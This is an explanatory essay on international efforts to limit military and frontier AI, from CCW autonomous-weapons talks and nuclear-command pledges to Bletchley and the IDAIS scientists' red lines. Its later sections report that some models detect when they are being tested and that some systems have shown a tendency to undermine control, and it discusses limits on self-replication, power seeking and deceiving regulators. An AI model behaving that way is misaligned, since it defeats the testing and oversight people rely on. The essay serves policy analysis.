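Weapons already in service also make drafting harder. A definition that required approval of every shot would outlaw Phalanx in automatic mode, and the navies that rely on it would not sign. A looser definition might allow almost any weapon that an officer has switched on. The experts' elements exclude weapons for which a person planning or carrying out the attack decides both the specific target and the timing. That exclusion covers many guided missiles, but it doesn't settle how much control the officer with the drone should have.

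American officials have generally preferred "judgement" to "control". The difference matters in practice because an officer can exercise good judgement in launching a weapon that she doesn't control afterwards. In 2025 the Dutch chair tried to satisfy supporters of both terms with a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. States that accepted the wording still disagreed about its meaning. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgement in the experts' report "do not establish new legal standards" and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control. If that reading is correct, Turkey could accept the phrase without changing any of its weapons.

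### Votes, the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so it can pass resolutions that some states would block in the CCW, but these don't bind states. Its First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament matters, has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
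|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The number of states voting in favour has hardly changed, but the resolutions' requests have become stronger. In 2023 the resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. The resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Keeping about 160 votes for the stronger text is some progress. But the United States switched to voting against in 2025, and the CCW works by consensus, so it can't go ahead without it. In 2026 Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus also voted against, and China abstained.

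The United States had meanwhile sponsored an alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Announced in February 2023 and revised that November, it is a voluntary list of good practices. Endorsing states agree to measures such as reviewing the legality of new weapons, testing systems throughout their life, training operators, and maintaining a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by late 2024.

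The declaration fits the American directive so well that endorsing it required little of the Pentagon. It may have meant more to smaller armies that had no policy on military AI, because it gave them a ready-made one. Showing this would require finding a ministry that adopted new testing or review procedures because it had endorsed the declaration, but endorsing states do not have to publish their procedures.

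The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began at The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments supported a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed the closing document, and both the United States and China declined. The later texts were more specific than the first, which may explain part of the decline. The decline is also consistent with a selection effect, in which governments become less willing to sign as the wording gets closer to plans they want to protect.

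### The review conference of November 2026

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was the obvious occasion to start negotiating one.

Three proposals were under consideration. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to produce a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, suggested taking until 2028, but he did so as the incoming chair of one of the conference's main committees, so his proposal is not evidence of Peru's position. The United States wanted five more years of work on a non-binding document, arguing that states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

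| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the review conference in a dispute over observers' rights. Observers include campaigners, international organisations and states outside the convention. The chair of the expert group had consulted them in an online meeting that January (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The parties never adopted an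 agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review the convention.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the closed-door bargaining. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the 2023 wording.

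On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight the majority gave up one phrase after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and the majority then dropped the presumption as well. At about 2 a.m. the draft was still a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorised any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

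The conference closed before dawn on Saturday, 21 November. 日本時事新聞 examined the final document that the UN disarmament office posted as adopted, which is due to be formally issued as CCW/CONF.VII/11. It instructs the experts to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument should specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The experts must also consider whether that law needs further development. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028 with a recommendation on the instrument's legal status, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

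The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called this "a significant step forward" (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The new mandate is a small advance because the experts now write the document itself instead of collecting elements for it. But it still includes the 2023 phrase about not prejudging the document's nature, so governments have postponed the main dispute for a second time. The experts must agree on their report by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can still prevent a binding protocol in 2028.

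The final document doesn't name the states that objected. Reports agree that the United States and Russia both opposed a treaty mandate, though for somewhat different reasons. The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also identified Russia as the state holding up the talks on the last scheduled day. Løvold's chronology suggests that Russia's refusal decided the final wording. But the two governments wanted similar results, and it is hard to know how far the United States would have resisted alone.

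Britain, France and Germany hold positions between those of these two powers and the seven states. France and Germany had promoted the two-tier approach, which includes at least a narrow ban. Britain had argued in earlier rounds that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and a new treaty was unnecessary. All three voted for the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023, and none was among the five opponents in October 2026. Britain's record shows that a government can support talks on "an instrument" without wanting a binding one.

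The October vote, which 163 states supported, was not a vote for a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the conference, gives a lower count of treaty supporters. Jurist describes those 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a treaty. The two figures also come from different bodies, since all UN members may vote in the First Committee but only the CCW's 128 parties decide in Geneva.

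Supporters of a protocol could also use Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a protocol and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of parties, now 65 or more, agree (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). But Article 8 also provides for adopting new protocols in the same way as the convention, which states adopted by consensus, so one state might still be able to block the protocol. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997.

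日本時事新聞 argues against leaving the consensus forum for a separate treaty, because a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Finland and the Baltic states gave much the same reason for leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Supporters of a separate treaty can answer that the mine ban changed practice for two decades before those departures, and that the consensus forum has so far given Japan no protection from its neighbours' weapons.

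### What armies did in the meantime

Armies adopted weapons with autonomous functions while the talks continued. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating by itself, though some newspapers called the episode the first autonomous killing.

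Radio jamming has made autonomy much more valuable in Ukraine. A pilot steering a small explosive drone by video often loses the signal in the last few hundred metres, where jammers are strongest. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the link fails. In February 2025 the German company Helsing said it would build 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. In July the drone-software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits capable of terminal guidance.

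Whether such drones cross the proposed red line depends on whether a person or the software chooses the target. If the pilot marks a particular truck and orders the attack, the drone probably isn't an autonomous weapon under the experts' elements. A software update that lets it search for any truck would bring it within the definition, but an inspector couldn't detect the change by looking at the airframe. In October 2023 the makers of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that it had already carried out some strikes without an operator. This is their own claim about their product, and such claims also attract buyers.

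The best-known case from Gaza is Lavender, a software system that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews about it with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a bombing. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers were right, a person approved every strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. The treaty proposals would therefore largely not have restricted it, even though the requirement for "meaningful" human control was supposed to rule out something close to a twenty-second review.

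The US Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but fielded only hundreds. Technical and purchasing problems caused the delay, and diplomacy had no visible part in it. In a 2026 contract dispute, the Pentagon also rejected limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance set by one of its suppliers, the AI developer Anthropic.

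Most national policy changes that can be linked to the campaign are themselves declarations. In July 2018 Belgium's parliament called for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons and asked the government to ensure that Belgian forces never used them. The resolution's timing and wording are consistent with the campaign's influence. Belgium gave up little, because it had no significant programme. The resolution did not change Belgium's arsenal, but it may have helped settle its foreign policy, since Belgium later became one of the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation.

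Britain's defence ministry adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" in its 2022 policy on military AI. The Dutch chair's 2025 paper has similar wording, which suggests that British officials and the Geneva diplomats were drawing on the same vocabulary, though either group could have influenced the other.

There is no well-documented case of a major army cancelling a weapon because of the Geneva talks. The talks could still have had some effect. Military lawyers may have discouraged designs that never reached a budget, and companies such as Helsing advertise that a human makes the critical decisions, perhaps because the campaign made letting machines make them disreputable. But commanders have other reasons to want control of their weapons, including the danger to their own troops, and armies adopted more autonomy where jamming made it useful.

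### Nuclear command

Governments have found it easier to agree that a machine must never decide to fire a nuclear weapon. Before reaching any understanding with China, the United States publicly promised in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States that summer. In its first version of the Political Declaration, the United States asked other states to accept the same rule, but the version they endorsed in November 2023 omitted it. The Seoul blueprint of 2024 restored the rule without China's support.

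On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official account included the same point. The two leaders had never made such a statement together before. Human control was already US policy, so under the timing test the statement cannot have caused American restraint. It was more informative about China, which had said less in public about AI and nuclear command.

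The Lima wording is also narrower than the American policy, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Posture Review extends to actions that inform that decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system replaced Petrov and passed a mistaken warning to a president with only a few minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, and both governments could truthfully say they had kept their Lima promise.

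Armed forces want AI in nuclear command to support commanders' decisions. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI would help commanders process information faster but must never make decisions for them. No nuclear power had announced plans to let software order a launch, so the Lima statement did not require the US or China to give up anything it openly wanted.

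In November 2026, after President Donald Trump's trip to Asia, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). As Bessent described it, the understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but its standard is weaker than the one in the Lima statement, because a human who approves a list of target types in the morning is "involved" in whatever the drones hit that afternoon.

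The report appeared on 20 November, the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, where American diplomats were opposing a mandate for binding rules. A government can favour human involvement and still refuse to make it a legal duty, but the two positions together suggest that the understanding with Xi was not meant to lead to a treaty.

Bessent's statement is also only the American account of a conversation with China. After Lima, the public American and Chinese accounts both included the commitment. Bessent's statement alone can't establish what Xi accepted, or whether Beijing would describe the duty as human control, human involvement or something looser. A joint text, or a Chinese account with matching language, would be much better evidence.

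Neither statement provides for verification, which would be unusually hard in nuclear command. Outsiders can check published doctrine and legislation, such as the policy Congress set in December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. But they can't inspect the software. Even if one side showed the other a launch procedure in which two officers had to turn keys, the demonstration would reveal little about the programs that generate attack warnings.

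## Principles, open letters and first summits, 2017 to 2023

Researchers and campaigners wrote the first statements on AI outside the military, and they asked for little that anyone could check. Their requests became more specific as AI systems improved. In 2017 researchers called for "strict safety and control measures" for AI designed to copy itself. By July 2023 seven companies had promised the White House to test their models for that ability.

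### Asilomar and the Universal Guidelines

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, invited AI researchers to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose three founders took part, described the meeting as the sequel to one in Puerto Rico two years earlier. The 2017 meeting produced the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 statements. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the list, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

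The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles include only statements that at least 90% of conference participants supported, which helps explain why they are so undemanding. For example, they say developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but they don't set any standards. Principle 22 comes closest to a capability red line. It covers systems that improve or replicate themselves in a way that could make them rapidly more powerful or numerous. Developers may still build such systems under strict controls, and each developer can decide what counts as strict. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 but imposed no new duties on anyone.

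Campaigners' proposals read more like legislation. The Public Voice, a coalition that the American privacy group EPIC coordinates, released twelve principles in Brussels in October 2018. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) lists more than 150 experts and 40 organisations as supporters. The principles, titled *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), would forbid any institution from keeping a secret profiling system and any national government from keeping a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice said it singled out governments because competition and regulation might restrain a private company's scores, but nothing would counterbalance a state's score.

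The last of the twelve principles, the "termination obligation", requires an institution to shut down its AI system if human control of the system is no longer possible. This was an early attempt to turn worries about runaway AI into a duty for a named party. But by the time control is impossible, shutting the system down may be impossible too. A workable duty would have to begin earlier, perhaps when a system first resists a shutdown command in testing, and would have to name the person who decides whether to shut it down.

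No developer is known to have shut down a system because of the guidelines. Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC in 2018, later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which ranks countries' AI policies. Seven years after the guidelines, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) still recommends that governments adopt a termination obligation.

### UNESCO's words and its members' cameras

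In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The sentence defines neither term, and members apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis".

China was among the UNESCO members that adopted it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) notes that the United States did not, because it had left UNESCO. The United States rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

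IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some members were known to carry out the kind of surveillance they had just renounced. Several have since expanded it. Russia, which offers the clearest comparison over time, invaded Ukraine in February 2022, three months after the UNESCO vote. It has since extended facial recognition from five regions to 62, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society*. Police use it to stop people who have protested before and may be on their way to protest again. CIVICUS is an alliance of activist groups, and a count of regions doesn't show how many people the cameras identify, but the expansion is hard to dispute.

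UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iranian officials were using drones to watch women in public places. One Tehran university had installed facial recognition at its gate to find women without headscarves, according to a news report on AccessWDUN.

Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government founded and partly funds, reached similar conclusions about China. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* summarises their findings that police can identify suspects with AI-enabled surveillance, that AI helps draft indictments, and that cameras in some prisons monitor inmates' faces for emotion. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) also covers the use of language models to monitor public opinion in ethnic minority languages.

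All three governments were watching their populations before 2021, so the Recommendation didn't cause this surveillance, but it didn't stop it either. The problem also arises in democracies. British police scan crowds with live facial recognition, and the government funded more camera vans in 2025. Civil liberties groups call this mass surveillance. The police reply that they compare faces with a watchlist and delete those that don't match. The UNESCO sentence doesn't define mass surveillance, so both sides can claim to respect it.

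UNESCO has had more success in getting governments to complete assessments. It developed a "readiness assessment", which examines whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to adopt AI ethically. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) names fifteen countries that had completed one, from Brazil to Senegal. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India published its own in early 2026. These governments would not have done this without the Recommendation, and some may write better laws as a result. But Saudi Arabia is also among the fifteen, and a government can complete the assessment without reducing its use of surveillance cameras. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) credits the Recommendation with a regional framework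 in Latin America, which is another example of its influence on wording.

The EU's ban on social scoring can't be credited to UNESCO, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's vote. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* described the UNESCO text as following soon after that proposal. UNESCO's language on mass surveillance would have been a better test of its influence, because AlgorithmWatch complained in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) that the Commission's draft lacked it. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 restricts some kinds of biometric identification, but it contains no general ban on mass surveillance.

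### Two statements in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. They also wanted developers to use those months to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit.

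The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked developers to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No earlier statement had made such a definite request. But the limit was hard to apply because there was no agreed measure of how "powerful" a model is, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it had used to train GPT-4. A rival therefore could not have known for certain whether its next training run would exceed the limit.

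No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter, so OpenAI was following its own schedule. On 10 May, seven weeks into the proposed pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most tests.

Musk's conduct was harder to reconcile with the letter. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched it publicly in July. On a strict reading he didn't break the letter's terms, since xAI's first model, Grok, came out in November and was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own tests. But xAI kept scaling up, and it trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with about ten times the computing power it had used for Grok 2.

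Musk's signature is poor evidence of what he would have given up, because it is consistent with two motives. A developer may sincerely want everyone to stop and still see no point in stopping alone, and the letter did ask *all* laboratories to pause. But a pause that applied only above GPT-4's level would also have held back the leader while a newcomer caught up.

The letter did have some effect on politicians. In April a group of European Parliament members negotiating the AI Act called for a world summit on AI. They found parts of the letter alarmist but said they shared its central concern.

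On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, though none of them had signed the March letter. Their companies have since trained much larger models, which doesn't violate the statement because it contains no commitment or request to do or stop doing anything.

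The statement may still have mattered as an admission, because after May 2023 a legislator who raised the possibility of catastrophe could quote the people building the technology. Eight days after the statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. But he had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May to discuss the same risks, so the statement was probably one influence among several.

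### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

The July commitments also exempted existing products, because they applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than each company's own best.

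The first commitment was to *red-team* new models, which means having people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Companies were to give "significant attention" to weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, societal risks such as bias, and models' capacity to copy themselves. Six years earlier, self-replication had appeared in a principle about strict controls. Now the companies promised to test for it, but they made no promise about what they would do if they found it, so the commitment was still not a red line.

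The scorecard by Wang and colleagues covers what the sixteen signatories had published by 31 December 2024. The researchers took each indicator word for word from the commitments. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. The whole team settled any disagreement between the two scorers. They searched key documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more, but accepted only evidence from the companies, not leaks or press reports.

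| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
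| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The top six companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the most advanced developers. Each scored at least 60%, and together they averaged 74%, against about 41% for the other ten. Membership may have helped, since the Forum lets companies share information on risks and publishes guidance on voluntary commitments. But its members are also large companies that train frontier models, and they have the most safety staff and the most to report. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored no better than the September group. This suggests that the type of company mattered more than the date of signing, though one company isn't enough to establish that, and most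 of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

Scores differed even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label or trace AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
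| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study reports Palantir's score on weight security as 0% in one place and 100% in another. Weight security is the weakest area with either figure.

The 92% score for labelling overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and automatically received full marks. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the study.

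Red-teaming is the commitment closest to an audit, and the results were weak. Eight companies showed that they had used outside testers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks. Amazon described several rounds of testing but published no evidence that it had tested for self-replication. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

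A zero means only that the scorers did not find enough public evidence. Secrecy may explain the zeros on model weights, but it is a poor explanation for the zeros on rewards for reporting flaws, because most reward schemes work only if outsiders know about them. The eight companies that scored zero on rewards most likely had no scheme covering AI, or none that a researcher could rely on. Salesforce claimed credit for a reward programme but did not state that it covered the company's AI systems, so the scorers did not award the point.

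Another limit matters more for judging influence. The study records what companies were doing at the end of 2024, but nobody had scored them before July 2023. The AI search tool looked for actions from the beginning of 2023, so companies may have received some points for things they did before they signed.

Dates from other sources give a mixed picture of whether the White House pledge changed what companies did. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could replicate itself, so this testing came before the pledge. The evidence for an effect is stronger on labelling. Six companies in the study sit on the steering committee of the main technical standard for tracing digital content. Adobe and Microsoft helped found that effort in 2021, but Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the committee in 2024, after signing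 the pledge. The pledge may have encouraged them to join, but so may a year of elections and fake images and an EU law that was about to require labels.

### Bletchley

The summit Sunak had announced took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories included both China and the United States, which was unusual for a text on AI safety.

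The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether by accident or on purpose. They mentioned misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, along with older concerns such as privacy and fairness. They agreed to work towards a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies in response, and to meet again. They also wanted more transparency from companies and better tools for safety testing from one another.

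The Declaration contains no red line. It does not name any use of AI that a state must give up or any ability that a developer must not build, and it sets no threshold, registration requirement or deadline. Governments also acknowledged that their approaches might differ, so each could sign and keep its existing policy. This surely made it easier to bring in both the United States and China, but it also means that no later conduct by either government could count as a violation.

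A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on testing. Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. Progress was slow at first. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given British testers access to models before release.

Days before the summit, six large developers had also published their safety policies because the British government asked them to. Publishing a policy requires little of a company, but this is one of the few company actions in 2023 that can be traced to a government's initiative.

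The most tangible results were the British and American AI safety institutes, though they were less closely tied to the Declaration than they appear. Britain had set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million, and Sunak announced on 26 October that it would become the AI Safety Institute, a week before countries signed the Declaration at Bletchley. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the summit's first day, two days after Biden had issued an executive order on AI. Both governments had clearly made their plans at home. The summit gave them an audience and a deadline, which may have brought the announcements forward.

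The stronger case for Bletchley's influence is that other countries then set up institutes like Britain's. Japan opened one in February 2024, also called the AI Safety Institute, and others followed. In November 2024 the United States convened a network of these institutes to work on shared methods for testing and risk assessment. They probably would not have spread so quickly without the British example and a series of summits at which ministers wanted something to announce. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models.

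The scientific report depended more on the summit itself. Sunak had proposed it in his October speech, but the many governments that would nominate experts had to agree to it first, which they did at Bletchley. Bengio became the report's chair. The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It gives governments a common account of the risks and, by design, makes no specific policy recommendations. It includes evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes testing less reliable.

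The report still depends on Britain, whose AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. The list of those that nominated panel members for the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States.

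## The scientists' red lines of 2024 and the limit on self-replication

Four months after the Bletchley summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists named abilities that developers must not build, which the governments at Bletchley had not done. The scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that had begun near Oxford the day before the Bletchley summit. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among the participants: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research also signed the resulting statement, but their signatures did not bind their companies.

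### Five limits

The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five limits and described the list as incomplete.

| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Ability |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly" increase its own power and influence | Conduct |
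| Weapons | Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Help given to people, and conduct |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Ability |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | Ability |

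The limit on deception protects the other four, because a test is of little use if the system can hide what it would do outside the test.

Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, complain that the five limits look "somewhat ad hoc" and lack a theory to justify them. They accept that the statement, which Yi Zeng himself had signed, was only a first step. The lack of measurements is probably a bigger problem, because a tester can manage without a theory of existential risk but has to know how much help towards a weapon counts as "substantial".

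The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the limits. They wanted governments to introduce registration immediately for models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, though they didn't suggest any figures. An international audit would check whether each country's regulations, rather than companies' models, met a global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The scientists also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

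On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which was encouraging but not a commitment.

### Who has to prove what

The scientists in Beijing also put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the lines. They suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as evidence, but did not specify who had to be convinced.

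The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, settled that point. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require developers to satisfy their national authorities that their systems, whether released or still in development, would stay within limits like those set in Beijing. The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds at capability levels where a model might be approaching a line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but for models above them, developers would have to submit a *safety case*, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the safety case.

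If an evaluator spends two weeks trying to get a model to copy itself and doesn't succeed, the model passes under most testing arrangements. Under the Venice proposal, the developer would still have to explain why two more months, or better tools, wouldn't change the result. The signatories wanted this because they thought testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model.

The standard is very demanding. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, so a strict regulator might have to refuse every model above the threshold. Some signatories may have thought that was the right result. A developer could fairly reply that the standard amounts to a ban that nobody has openly proposed.

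The Venice statement also went further on audits, calling on states to require that outside auditors examine models before deployment, with enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. An international body would ensure that states adopted registration, disclosure and "tripwires", and might later make market access depend on compliance. The statement called for monitoring after release as well, since models may behave differently when they interact with other AI systems.

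The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the signatories called for safety assurance from frontier developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and "verifiable" global red lines on behaviour. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation whose head signed the statement, noted that much of the content repeated earlier statements. Those statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger, but in Shanghai the signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

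### What the limit on self-replication forbids

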